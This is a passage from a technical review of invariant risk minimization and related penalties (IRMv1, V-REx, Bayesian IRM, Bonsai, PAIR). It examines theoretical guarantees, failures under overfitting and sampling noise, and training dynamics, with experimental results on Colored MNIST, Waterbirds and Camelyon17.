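The second comparison allows spurious features that the label causes, or that share a hidden cause with it. The model is the linear one from Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues, with bounded variables and the same noise variance in every environment. It also needs a stronger form of general position, in which the risk gradients must differ enough in every direction at all predictors that are not close to the stable rule. If the number of samples exceeds

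(16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2H/δ),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, IRM with a limit of ε/2 finds coefficients whose squared distance from the stable rule is at most ε. ERM stays biased however much data it has.

With the same values as before, IRM needs about 28,000 samples to get within a distance of 0.32 and about 2.8 million to get within 0.1. Halving the distance takes 16 times as much data. The paper extends the result to polynomials, but the number of environments must then grow like the number of features raised to the polynomial's degree. For 20 features and degree 2, that is on the order of 400 environments.

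Four two-class versions of Colored MNIST tested these predictions. They differ in how the colour becomes linked to the label. The entries are test errors in per cent for ERM and IRMv1:

| Source of the link | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 60,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of images, labels without noise | 47 / 43 | 16 / 15 | 8 / 10 |
| Colour shares a cause with the label | 65 / 66 | 67 / 59 | 68 / 45 |
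| Label causes colour (original version) | 78 / 77 | 75 / 60 | 72 / 33 |
| Both of the last two | 65 / 67 | 62 / 51 | 60 / 33 |

Only the first version is a covariate shift, and the two methods perform similarly on it at most sample sizes. On the other versions, IRMv1 is clearly better, but only from about 10,000 samples. With a shared cause, IRMv1 has an error of 45%, which is not much better than guessing.

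### What to check before using a penalty

These results suggest that the value of either penalty depends on how the labels were produced. If people assigned them by looking at the invariant content of the input, neither penalty has a general advantage over ERM once data are plentiful. The penalties are more likely to help if the label comes from outside the input, such as a later diagnosis, and the input contains effects of the label or traces of a hidden cause. Ahuja and colleagues mention an exception for blurred photographs, where labellers may rely on the background.

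The environments must also overlap. Photographs and sketches of birds, for example, may not overlap even in a good representation. For environments that do, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* proposes a simple test: train an ERM model on each and see whether the models disagree. Strong disagreement suggests that the models rely on spurious features, although small samples or overly simple models can also cause it.

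*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) complicates the advice about labels. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues compared ERM and IRMv1 on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They created shortcuts by letting the label determine an inserted word, by giving the shortcut and the label a shared cause, or by selecting examples. When they reversed the shortcuts at test time, IRMv1 was more accurate than ERM in all nine combinations of text type and shortcut method, by 7 to 58 percentage points.

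IRMv1 was ahead under selection even without added label noise, with accuracies of 83% against 75% on news, 71% against 56% on book reviews and 71% against 54% on films. This doesn't contradict the prediction for fully informative features, because Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on fixed text features from DistilBERT, a small language model. Those features don't determine the label completely, so a shortcut can still add information. Whether the prediction applies depends on how much of the label the model, rather than a human reader, can recover from the invariant features.

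The results on news articles with inserted words fit this explanation. News topics are easy to recognise, and without label noise ERM scored 81% and IRMv1 73%. When 20% of the labels were flipped before the words were inserted, ERM fell to 41% and IRMv1 scored 80%. These comparisons are somewhat biased towards IRMv1, because Grunenwald and colleagues chose its penalty strength by test accuracy. The results for shared causes are less certain, since ERM scored higher than IRMv1 on all three datasets in the search for that penalty strength.

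They also identify two changes that make IRM fail. If the hidden cause affects the label differently in each environment, there is no stable relation to find. If the label causes the text, a change in how common each label is also changes the best prediction from the text, even when each label still produces text in the same way.

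## Flexible networks and limited data

Most of the guarantees so far assume linear predictors and unlimited data. Neural networks learn much more complicated rules from a limited number of examples. They can treat inputs that resemble the training data differently from all others, and they can fit the training examples so closely that the penalties are almost zero whether or not the learned features are invariant.

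### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* extends the Gaussian model behind its linear threshold to the nonlinear case, where any function that loses no information may mix the hidden features and the representation may also be nonlinear. For this setting, Theorem 6.1 constructs a predictor that looks invariant in training but behaves like ERM elsewhere.

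Suppose the spurious features Z2 have variance 1 in each of their dₛ dimensions. The construction places a ball of radius √(ρ·dₛ), with ρ > 1, around each training environment's mean μₑ and another around −μₑ, one for each label. The predictor then follows two rules:

- **Inside the balls**, the representation outputs only the invariant features, and the predictor equals the optimal invariant predictor.
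- **Outside the balls**, the representation outputs all the features, and the predictor equals the ERM solution.

In high dimensions, nearly all points from such a Gaussian lie at a distance close to √dₛ from the mean, so a slightly larger ball contains almost all of them. The share of training inputs outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−dₛ · min(ρ − 1, (ρ − 1)²)/8).

With 1,000 spurious dimensions and ρ = 1.5, p is about 3 in 100 trillion. With 100 dimensions, it is about 4%.

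The penalty is tiny because the spurious part of the representation is zero inside the balls, so changing its coefficients has no effect there. Only inputs outside the balls contribute to the gradient, so the gradient is roughly proportional to p and its square to p². If the ERM rule predicts better outside the balls, it lowers the risk in proportion to p. At any finite penalty strength, this gain exceeds the penalty once dₛ is large enough. V-REx also fails to rule out this predictor. If risk is the share of classification errors, risks differ by at most p across environments, so their variance is at most p²/4.

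The theorem requires the test environment's mean to be at least (√ρ + δ)·√dₛ away from every μₑ and −μₑ. With E training environments, the predictor then matches ERM on all but a fraction 2E/(√π·δ) · exp(−δ²) of test inputs. For three environments, 1,000 dimensions, ρ = 1.5 and δ = 2, that fraction is 3% and the required distance is about 102.

A much smaller distance is enough, because the proof overestimates how widely the test inputs spread in any one direction. If the test mean is 30 away from a training mean, a typical test input is about √(30² + 1,000) ≈ 44 away from that training mean, while the ball's radius is 39. Two means drawn at random from a standard Gaussian would be about 45 apart, so inputs from even an ordinary new environment could fall outside the balls.

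Points outside the balls are a problem only if the ERM rule fails there. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the error exceeds 97.5% minus the small share given above if the test mean is a sufficiently strong negative combination of the training means and the ERM classifier predicts reasonably well in each training environment. Exactly reversing one training environment would not cause this failure, because the reversed mean, −μₑ, is the centre of one of the balls.

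The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training finds it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. With 1,000 dimensions, a realistic training set would contain no input outside the balls, so the data could not distinguish this predictor from the truly invariant one. Which one a network learns would depend on its design and how training proceeds.

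*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) gives conditions on the training distributions and the dimension of the feature space under which the solution to the full two-level problem minimises the worst-case risk.

### When a network fits every training label

A network interpolates the data when it fits every training label exactly. With the squared error, the IRMv1 derivative in each environment is the average of 2f(f − Y), which is zero if f = Y for every example. The risks are also all zero, so their variance is zero. Both penalties are therefore zero whether the network fits the labels by using the animal, by using the background or by memorising each photograph.

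Cross-entropy never reaches zero, but the same problem appears gradually. Code the labels as 1 and −1, and suppose that the output times the label, known as the margin, is the same for every example:

| Margin | Cross-entropy | IRMv1 penalty × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0021 |
| 20 | 0.0000000021 | 0.000000000017 |

With a penalty strength of 10,000, the IRM penalty is over a thousand times larger than the loss at a margin of 5, but less than 1% of the loss at a margin of 20. The V-REx penalty also shrinks faster than the loss, because the variance of the training risks is at most δ²/4 when none of them exceeds δ.

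These calculations apply only to the examples used for training. On new examples from the same environments, both penalties can still be large.

### Malign overfitting

An interpolating network could still happen to rely on invariant features. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that there are simple problems in which no interpolating method can be expected to do so. In their model, each input is a vector with d dimensions:

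X = Y·μ_c + θ·Y·μ_s + noise with variance σ² in each dimension.

The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the invariant direction μ_c is perpendicular to the spurious direction μ_s. The environments differ only in θ, which lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 in the first training environment and θ₂ ≠ 1 in the second. With unlimited data, these two environments would be enough for either penalty to remove the single spurious direction.

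A linear classifier with coefficients w has an error of at least 50% at θ = −1 if w·μ_s is at least as large as w·μ_c, because the spurious part then cancels or outweighs the invariant part. Theorem 1 holds for any sample sizes above 65 per environment and any sufficiently small positive margin, provided that θ₂ is not too far below zero. It states that for some signal strengths, noise level and dimension, each of the following has a probability of at least 99%:

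- A simple average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, fits all the training labels.
- Any learned classifier that fits all the training labels with the given margin has an error of at least 50% for some θ.
- A two-stage method that does not have to fit all the labels has an error below any chosen target for every θ.

A classifier that uses only μ_c would also fit all the training labels in this setting, but the data do not distinguish it from other interpolating classifiers.

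The reason lies in the geometry of high dimensions. When d is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. The learned classifier is in effect a weighted sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and it can fit an example with a margin only by giving that example enough positive weight. Let A and B be the total weights of the two environments. Then, approximately,

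w·μ_c = (A + B)·‖μ_c‖² and w·μ_s = (A + θ₂B)·‖μ_s‖².

If θ₂ = 0, removing the spurious direction requires A = 0, but every example in the first environment needs a positive weight.

In their simulations, Wald and colleagues used 800 examples with θ = 1 and 100 with θ = 0, and made μ_s twice as long as μ_c. With equal weights, w·μ_s is about 3.6 times w·μ_c. This ratio would fall below 1 only if each example with θ = 0 had more than 24 times the weight of one with θ = 1. A smaller margin allows more unequal weights, so the theorem requires a stronger spurious signal.

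The theorem applies to IRMv1 and V-REx only if they interpolate, that is, fit all the training labels. In the simulations, both had clearly higher worst-case accuracy than ERM when there were few dimensions. As the dimension grew, they began to interpolate and their worst-case accuracy approached ERM's, with IRMv1 becoming almost indistinguishable from ERM. Wald and colleagues also prove that, for losses such as cross-entropy, IRMv1 with a vanishing penalty on the size of the coefficients approaches the classifier with the largest margin on the pooled data.

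Their two-stage method splits the data from each environment in half. It uses the first halves to train a separate classifier for each environment, and these classifiers may interpolate their training data. It then uses the second halves to choose one weight for each classifier, subject to an invariance constraint. In the version they analyse, the average output for examples with Y = 1 must be the same in both environments.

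For example, if θ is 1 for one classifier and 0.5 for the other, the classifiers approach μ_c + μ_s and μ_c + 0.5·μ_s. Adding them with weights of −0.5 and 1 gives 0.5·μ_c, which removes the spurious direction. The second stage fits only these two weights, so it cannot satisfy the constraint by memorising examples.

Wald and colleagues also tested the idea on Waterbirds, using a fairness penalty in place of IRMv1 or V-REx. They trained linear classifiers on 50 to 2,500 random features computed from a fixed image network and measured how much the rate of missed waterbirds differed between land and water backgrounds. With ordinary one-stage training, the penalty reduced this gap only when there were fewer than about 1,000 features, the point at which the classifier began to interpolate. With two-stage training, the penalty reduced the gap by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of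 features.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee for interpolating methods, but it doesn't imply that they fail on every dataset. Its proof covers only linear classifiers and uses signal strengths and a dimension chosen to make interpolation harmful.

### Sampling noise and the null predictor

Limited data cause a different problem for a predictor that is too simple to memorise examples. Even a truly invariant feature has slightly different correlations with the label in different samples. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, where α is the error rate of the digit and β that of the colour. They compare three exact environments with slightly perturbed versions:

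| Environment | Exact (α, β) | Perturbed (α, β) | Average label when the digit is 1, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.25, 0.1) | (0.245, 0.105) | 0.510 |
| Second | (0.25, 0.2) | (0.255, 0.195) | 0.490 |
| Third | (0.25, 0.3) | (0.251, 0.302) | 0.498 |

In the exact environments, the average label is 0.5 whenever the digit is 1, and both full IRM and IRMv1 with a hard constraint select the digit rule. In the perturbed environments, these averages differ between environments by up to 0.02, so the digit rule is not exactly invariant and only the null predictor satisfies the constraint. Perturbations of this size are realistic, since the standard error of α is already 0.005 with 7,500 examples.

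IRMv1 with a moderate penalty strength is more robust. In the perturbed environments, the digit rule 0.5·X1 has a total penalty of 0.000051, and its total risk (half the mean squared error) is 0.374 lower than the null predictor's. The null predictor therefore has the lower objective only if λ exceeds about 7,300. Kamath and colleagues found that the solutions for the exact and perturbed environments were similar at low penalty strengths, but that the perturbed solution abruptly collapsed to zero as the strength increased.

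With n examples per environment, the estimated correlation between digit and label has a variance of 0.75/n. This gives the digit rule an expected penalty of about 0.19/n per environment, while its risk is 0.125 below the null predictor's. The null predictor therefore takes over when λ reaches about 2n/3. λ should increase with n, but more slowly than n, so that training approaches the hard constraint without collapsing to the null predictor.

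When the environments are similar, removing a spurious feature takes a very large λ, so a low λ can leave it in. With little data from such environments, there may be no λ that removes the spurious feature and keeps the invariant one. Kamath and colleagues suggest relaxing full IRM so that a classifier's risk only has to be close to the lowest risk in each environment, but they leave open how to do this in practice.

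### Less data makes the penalties behave like ERM

The two-bit predictor collapses because it has only four outputs and cannot fit the noise. A neural network can, and the experiments of Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, show a drift towards ERM instead. They halved the number of Colored MNIST images per training environment and measured accuracy in three test environments, in which the colour was wrong for 10%, 20% and 90% of images:

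| Method | Images per environment | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25,000 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 16.4 |
| IRMv1 | 25,000 | 71.4 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| IRMv1 | 12,500 | 73.2 | 71.7 | 58.5 |
| V-REx | 25,000 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 68.6 |
| V-REx | 12,500 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 61.3 |
| Meta-IRM | 25,000 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| Meta-IRM | 12,500 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 68.3 |

With less data, IRMv1 and V-REx relied more on colour, becoming more accurate where it was helpful and less accurate where it was misleading. The IRMv1 training penalty was close to zero at every sample size, so it did not reveal this greater reliance.

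Bae and colleagues propose meta-IRM, which takes a training step on one environment and then measures the updated network's loss on another. It adjusts the original network so that the loss after such steps is low, and also penalises the standard deviation of these losses. A step that makes the network rely more on one environment's spurious correlation should help less in the other. Using the same environment for both the training step and the loss measurement reduced accuracy on reversed colours from 70.4% to 13.6%.

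The method was also more robust than IRMv1 to a small difference in label noise between environments, which imitates sampling error. Its advantage was less consistent on film reviews with misleading punctuation. With 25% label noise, it scored 62.2% against 62.0% for IRMv1, and without noise it scored 73.0% against 67.4%.

Bae and colleagues also tested the effect of too few environments, rather than too little data. They added a small patch to each image as a second spurious feature. The colour was wrong for 10% of images in one environment and 20% in the other, while the patch was wrong for 20% in the first and 10% in the second. When both features were wrong for 90% of images, IRMv1 scored 13.4% and V-REx 13.5%.

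More images would not solve this, because the two environments mirror each other. If a model detects both features equally well, the ERM solution has the same risk in both environments and the same rescaling is optimal in both, so both penalties are zero. Meta-IRM scored 54.5%, but only 57–58% in environments like the training ones, so it learned little about the digits.

### Remedies for overfitting

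*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) attributes IRM's failures with deep networks mainly to overfitting and proves that IRM turns into ERM when the model overfits. Lin and colleagues instead compute the penalty from a posterior distribution over classifiers rather than a single classifier. The posterior describes which classifiers are plausible given the data, so it is wide when there are few examples. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) explains that this posterior is the same in every environment if the representation has captured the invariant features. Lin and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed earlier versions of IRM on four datasets.

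Sparse IRM, which Zhou, Lin and colleagues introduced in the same year, limits the network instead. Yoshida and Slavakis describe it as pruning, or removing parts of a large network. This reduces its capacity to fit the training data and makes IRMv1 effective again.

When training environments are similar, a spurious feature that predicts the label well in one of them does so in all of them. The training risk is then low, and by Theorem 3.1 of Yoshida and Slavakis, so is the IRMv1 penalty. IRMv1 can therefore treat the feature as invariant even though the penalty would be large in a different test environment. Yoshida and Slavakis address this problem with the per-example penalties described earlier.

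They tested this on a regression with five causal and five spurious features, whose correct coefficients are 1 and 0. In each training environment, the causal features and the noise in the spurious features have the same standard deviation. In the table, mm-IRMv1 is the version of their method with negative weights, and v-IRMv1 is the one with the variance term. The entries are mean squared errors of the causal and spurious coefficients:

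| Standard deviations in training | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 / 0.21 | 0.41 / 0.22 | 0.22 / 0.13 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 / 0.69 | 1.15 / 0.58 | 1.01 / 0.56 |

All three methods got worse as the environments became more alike, and mm-IRMv1 was the most accurate throughout. The gains in the first row are smaller than the variation between runs. In the last row, even mm-IRMv1 did no better on the causal coefficients than setting them all to zero, which would give an error of 1.

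Besides similarity, IRMv1 fails here because the regression has a false solution for any two standard deviations, even with unlimited data. This solution gives each spurious feature a coefficient of 0.2 and each causal feature about −0.04. It predicts accurately because it averages five noisy copies of the label, and multiplying its output by a constant would not improve it in either environment. Its total risk is lower than that of the causal rule in all three settings, so IRMv1 with a hard constraint would select it. The errors of this solution are 1.09 and 0.04, so IRMv1's much larger errors on the spurious coefficients must also reflect limited data or incomplete training.

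The image experiments used ResNet-18, a standard network large enough to overfit. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, and Colored FashionMNIST is a version of Colored MNIST with pictures of clothing:

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 |
| v-IRMv1 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 |
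| mm-IRMv1 | 66.8 | 73.5 | 72.7 | 59.0 |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 56.7 |
| Bayesian IRM with the variance term | 69.0 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 56.6 |

On Colored MNIST, IRMv1's training penalty was almost zero over the last 50 passes through the data, but its test accuracy was lower than that of mm-IRMv1 and v-IRMv1, whose penalties stayed higher. mm-IRMv1 did worse than v-IRMv1 on most image datasets, although it did better on Colored MNIST with a small three-layer network. Yoshida and Slavakis suggest that mm-IRMv1 usually did worse because the environment with the largest penalty can change abruptly during training, which makes optimisation unstable.

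The remedies improve on IRMv1 by up to 4.3 percentage points on Colored MNIST and 1.6 on Colored FashionMNIST, where colour is the spurious feature. None of them beats ERM on PACS, and on VLCS the largest gain over ERM is 1.3 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

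## How training and penalty strength decide which features are kept

Even when the best solution is invariant, gradient descent may not reach it. The result can depend on where training starts and on how strong the penalty is at each stage. People who use IRMv1 or V-REx therefore usually train with ERM first and apply the full penalty only later.

### Why training starts with ERM

A single stable feature shows why IRMv1 needs this. Let the prediction be βX. With half the mean squared error as the loss, the risk in each environment is

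L − cβ + qβ²/2,

where L is the null predictor's risk, c is the average of X·Y and q is the average of X². If c = 0.5 and q = 1 everywhere, the best coefficient is 0.5, and its risk is 0.125 below the null predictor's. The IRMv1 penalty, (−cβ + qβ²)², is zero at both β = 0 and β = 0.5, but it reaches 0.0039 halfway between them. At a penalty strength of 10,000, this creates a barrier of 39, about 300 times the gain from crossing it. A network with small random weights has outputs near zero, so it starts on the wrong side of the barrier. ERM carries it across before the penalty applies.

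Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, mapped the penalties in the two-bit model and found that the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties were both low near a small random start. They then trained nine methods on Colored MNIST after 0 to 250 epochs (passes through the data) of ERM. They tried five penalty strengths for each method and chose among them by test accuracy. Without this pretraining, all nine methods failed. IRMv1 reached 54.0% accuracy and V-REx 53.1%, compared with 68.9% and 69.3% after the best amount of pretraining. Too much pretraining, however, could lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

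A truly stable feature has equal risks in all environments at every β, so the barrier does not explain why V-REx failed. Sampling noise may partly explain it, because noise makes even a good digit feature look slightly unstable, and a strong penalty then hinders learning it.

Penalties can also fail when training starts from the right solution. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou trained a network on images without colour, then continued training it on coloured images with the strongest penalty in their search. Test accuracy fell as the network began to use colour. They suggest that the penalties either have false solutions or are too weak. Weak penalties are the more likely cause, because the false solutions that Kamath and colleagues found require label noise below about 15%, and these data have 25%.

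### Building a richer set of features

If the penalties are bad at discovering features, another method could find them first. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou propose an algorithm called Bonsai, which works in two stages:

- **Discovery.** Train a network, then separate the examples it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. Train a new network to minimise the larger of the losses on these two groups. Further rounds add more groups.
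- **Synthesis.** Train one network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones, using a shared representation with a separate linear classifier for each.

If the first network on Colored MNIST uses only colour, it classifies 85% of the training images correctly. Colour matches the label in every image it gets right and in none that it gets wrong, so no rule based on colour can do well in both groups. The digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in each group, so the second network has to learn it.

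The table shows test accuracies in per cent. In the last row, training could change only the classifier on top of the features.

| Starting point | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 27.3 | 54.0 | 53.1 |
| ERM | 27.3 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Bonsai | 43.4 | 66.5 | 70.3 |
| Bonsai, features frozen | 35.6 | 69.9 | 69.9 |

The penalties still matter here, because ERM keeps using colour even when the digit features are available. Rival methods such as PI look for the second-easiest feature, on the assumption that it is the right one. PI scored 70.9% on Colored MNIST but only 51.0% on a version in which the digit was the stronger feature. With frozen Bonsai features, IRMv1 scored 80.3% on that version and V-REx scored 84.0%.

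The penalties contributed much less on Camelyon17, a tissue-image dataset where the task is to detect tumours at a new hospital. With frozen Bonsai features, ERM reached 78.6%, IRMv1 79.1% and V-REx 79.5%. With ordinary training or ERM pretraining, all three scored between 68% and 71%, so nearly all of the gain came from the features. A third discovery round lowered the scores to between 73% and 76% because the features it found were less useful.

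### What ERM and IRMv1 each learn

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed the same problem in a two-layer network whose second layer stays fixed. Each input combines the digit and colour bits of the two-bit model with a patch of noise. Under conditions on the network and the data, they prove four results:

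- ERM learns both features at the same time, but it learns the spurious one faster if that feature is the more reliable on average in training.
- IRMv1 with a strong penalty and small random weights learns neither feature, however many environments there are.
- If ERM has converged on both features, the first IRMv1 step increases the weight on the invariant feature and reduces the weight on the spurious one.
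- If ERM has barely learned the invariant feature, the first IRMv1 step reduces its weight further.

The last two results assume linear activations, which make the network an ordinary linear classifier. The fourth can then be checked by hand for the original Colored MNIST, where it needs a further condition. If the digit has no weight yet, the IRMv1 penalty pushes that weight down when the weight on colour is below about 1.56 and up when it is above. A classifier fully trained on colour alone has a colour weight of 1.73, so the result requires pretraining to stop before the network has finished learning colour.

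Chen, Huang and colleagues also propose feature augmented training (FeAT). Like Bonsai, it groups examples by whether the current classifier gets them right, but it keeps training the same representation. Each round minimises the largest loss among the groups that earlier classifiers got wrong, while keeping each earlier classifier accurate on the examples it got right.

IRMv1 trained on frozen features scored 59.8% on the original Colored MNIST when the features came from ERM, 70.3% when they came from Bonsai and 70.6% when they came from FeAT. On a second version, with 10% label noise and training environments in which colour was wrong 20% and 25% of the time, the scores were 73.8%, 76.7% and 82.3%. V-REx gained less from FeAT, rising from 66.0% to 70.8% on the first version and from 81.2% to 84.7% on the second. The number of rounds also matters, as a third round on the original version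 cut the accuracy of FeAT's own classifier from 70.6% to 10.1%.

Their results on Camelyon17 suggest that learning features is not always the main difficulty. A linear classifier fitted to frozen features, using a random split of the training and test data, reached 95.1% with ERM features, 95.2% with Bonsai features and 95.3% with FeAT features. Without data from the test hospital, IRMv1 reached only 75.7%, 73.6% and 78.0% with the same three feature sets. ERM had therefore already learned enough to classify images from the new hospital, but the data from the training hospitals was not enough to identify which features to use.

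### Balancing several objectives

Pareto IRM treats risk and penalties as separate objectives. A predictor is Pareto optimal if no other predictor is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Chen, Zhou and colleagues show that the invariant predictor is not always Pareto optimal when the objectives are the average risk and the IRMv1 penalty.

In the two-bit model, IRMv1 can select a false solution over the digit rule because both have zero penalty but the false solution has a lower average risk. With 10% label noise, and colour wrong 11% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other, the false solution's risks are 0.121 and 0.217, while the digit rule's is 0.18 in both. Because the digit rule's risk is the same in both environments, adding the V-REx penalty as a third objective makes it Pareto optimal.

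Adding up the objectives with fixed weights can still miss a Pareto optimal predictor. Suppose three predictors have (risk, penalty) pairs (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). None is worse than another on both measures. With penalty strength λ, their totals are λ, 0.6 + 0.6λ and 1. The middle total is never the smallest, so no value of λ selects the middle predictor, even if it is the one we want.

The Pareto IRM optimiser, PAIR, starts with ERM, then adjusts the weights on the risk and the penalties at every step. The user sets how small each penalty should be relative to the risk. In most experiments, the relative preferences were 1 for the risk, 10¹⁰ for IRMv1 and 10¹² for V-REx. If PAIR met the preferences for the risk and IRMv1 exactly, the IRMv1 penalty would be ten billion times smaller than the risk.

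Over ten runs on the original Colored MNIST, PAIR scored 69.2%, compared with 65.8% for the same objectives with fixed weights. On the version with 10% label noise, PAIR scored 83.7% and the fixed weights scored 81.6%. V-REx alone scored 68.6% on the original and 82.9% on the 10% noise version, and PAIR's advantage over it was no larger than the variation between runs.

### Batch size and the choice of test environment

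The original Colored MNIST experiments computed each step from all 50,000 training images. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, argue that training without random variation between steps can get stuck in poor local solutions. They compared full batches with batches of 1,024 images. Their test used 19 environments, in which colour was wrong for 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of images. The gap is the difference between the best and the worst of the 19 accuracies:

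| Method | Full batch: average accuracy / gap | Small batch: average accuracy / gap |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.2 / 90.7 | – |
| IRMv1 | 67.1 / 3.4 | 68.3 / 2.0 |
| V-REx | 67.4 / 3.8 | 68.4 / 1.7 |
| Full-gradient version of IRMv1 | 65.4 / 4.7 | 68.4 / 1.3 |

Small batches improved all seven invariance methods in the study and removed most of the differences between them. They raised the average of the seven from 67.0% to 68.4%, while the best special technique for large batches raised it to 67.6%.

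The wider test also changed the ranking. IRM-Game beat IRMv1 in the usual test environment, where colour is wrong 90% of the time, but IRMv1 did better when colour was wrong less than 40% of the time and had the higher average. Testing in a single reversed environment can favour a model that has learned to use colour backwards.

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues also changed IRM's two-level training. Their method, BLOC-IRM, gives each environment its own classifier, updates each with one gradient step and averages the results. It then trains the representation to lower the averaged classifier's risk and its gradient in every environment. On two artificial tasks with larger images, BLOC-IRM scored 66.0% and 63.7%, compared with 64.4% and 61.5% for IRMv1. Nearly all the methods lost accuracy on Colored MNIST when the hidden layers had more than the usual 390 units.

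### Penalties that shrink a feature and penalties that remove it

Increasing the penalty strength can affect a spurious feature in very different ways, depending on the form of the penalty. *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, a paper of August 2026, explains this with mathematics from the physics of phase transitions. In its simplest model, a feature's coefficient is the product of two weights, β = wθ, as in a network with one weight in each of two layers. The risk in environment e is then

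Lₑ − cₑβ + qₑβ²/2.

Multiplying the prediction by a number close to 1 changes this risk at the rate −cₑβ + qₑβ². The IRMv1 penalty is the average square of this rate:

mean(c²)·β² − 2·mean(cq)·β³ + mean(q²)·β⁴.

If the null predictor has the same risk in every environment, the V-REx penalty is

Var(c)·β² − Cov(c, q)·β³ + Var(q)·β⁴/4.

Since β is a product of two weights, the gain from using the feature, cβ, is second order in the weights, while β² is fourth order. Halving both weights divides the gain by 4 but the leading penalty term by 16, so the gain is larger than the penalty when the weights are small enough. At any finite strength, either penalty can therefore shrink a shortcut the model has learned, but neither can remove it completely.

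The leading term of the V-REx penalty also explains why the coefficient shrank slowly in the earlier regression where only the noise in X2 varied. There c was the same in both environments, so the β² term vanished and the penalty began with β⁴, which makes the coefficient shrink roughly in proportion to the cube root of 1/λ. When c varies, the coefficient shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

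A second-order penalty, such as a multiple of w², competes with the gain on equal terms. Consider the objective

−aβ + (m + λ₄γ)β²/2 + (μ + λ₂γ)w²/2 + μθ²/2.

Here a is the average signal, m is the curvature of the risk, μ is the weight decay (an ordinary penalty on large weights) and γ measures the feature's sensitivity to the environment. The strengths of the second- and fourth-order penalties are λ₂ and λ₄. Setting the derivatives with respect to w and θ to zero and multiplying the two equations gives

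(a − (m + λ₄γ)β)² = μ(μ + λ₂γ).

For a positive signal, the coefficient is therefore

β = (a − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ),

or zero if the numerator is negative. The fourth-order penalty only increases the denominator, while the second-order penalty can bring the numerator to zero. With a = 0.5, μ = 0.01 and m = γ = 1, the coefficients are:

| Strength | Fourth-order penalty only | Second-order penalty only |
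|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.049 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 0.023 | 0.053 |
| 24.99 | 0.019 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.0049 | 0 |

The second-order penalty is weaker at low strengths but removes the feature completely at a strength of 24.99. This threshold depends on weight decay. Without weight decay, the network could make w smaller and θ larger, keeping β the same with almost no penalty, and no finite strength would remove the feature.

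Many second-order penalties also measure something different from IRM. MMD-mean, for example, penalises differences in a feature's average value between environments, so, like ISR-Mean, it can remove a feature whose relation to the label is stable. Another second-order method, IGA, penalises differences between the environments' gradients and does respond to changes in c.

### Why IRMv1 can drop a feature suddenly

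The β³ term in IRMv1 is negative for a feature with positive c, so it weakens the penalty on large coefficients. The paper therefore predicts that, as the penalty strength increases, a feature's coefficient can change non-monotonically and drop sharply under IRMv1, whereas V-REx mostly shrinks it gradually.

Two small cases show how a drop can occur. Let a shortcut be the only feature, with q = 1, an average c of 0.5 and no weight decay. V-REx gives β = 0.5/(1 + 2λ·Var(c)), which falls steadily as λ grows. For IRMv1, suppose that training starts from the ERM solution, β = 0.5, and follows the nearest minimum as λ increases:

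- If c is 0.4 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, β never falls below 0.478, however large λ becomes.
- If c is 0.3 and 0.7, β declines gradually to 0.35. At λ ≈ 21, that minimum disappears and β jumps to about 0.05.

A network that starts near zero under a strong penalty stays near zero. With the same objective, a network can therefore keep a shortcut it learned in ERM pretraining, or learn almost nothing if it wasn't pretrained. A well-learned invariant feature gives training another way to reduce the penalty, which fits the finding that for IRMv1 to work, the network must learn such a feature before IRMv1 training starts.

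### Tests on networks and images

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* tested these predictions on simulated data with a stable feature, a shortcut and four noise features. The data had four training environments, and the shortcut's relation to the label reversed at test time. In networks with product weights, MMD-mean suppressed the shortcut at finite penalty strengths, V-REx shrank it gradually, and IRMv1 had a non-monotonic path. The same broad patterns appeared in standard ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers, but the changes happened at different penalty strengths.

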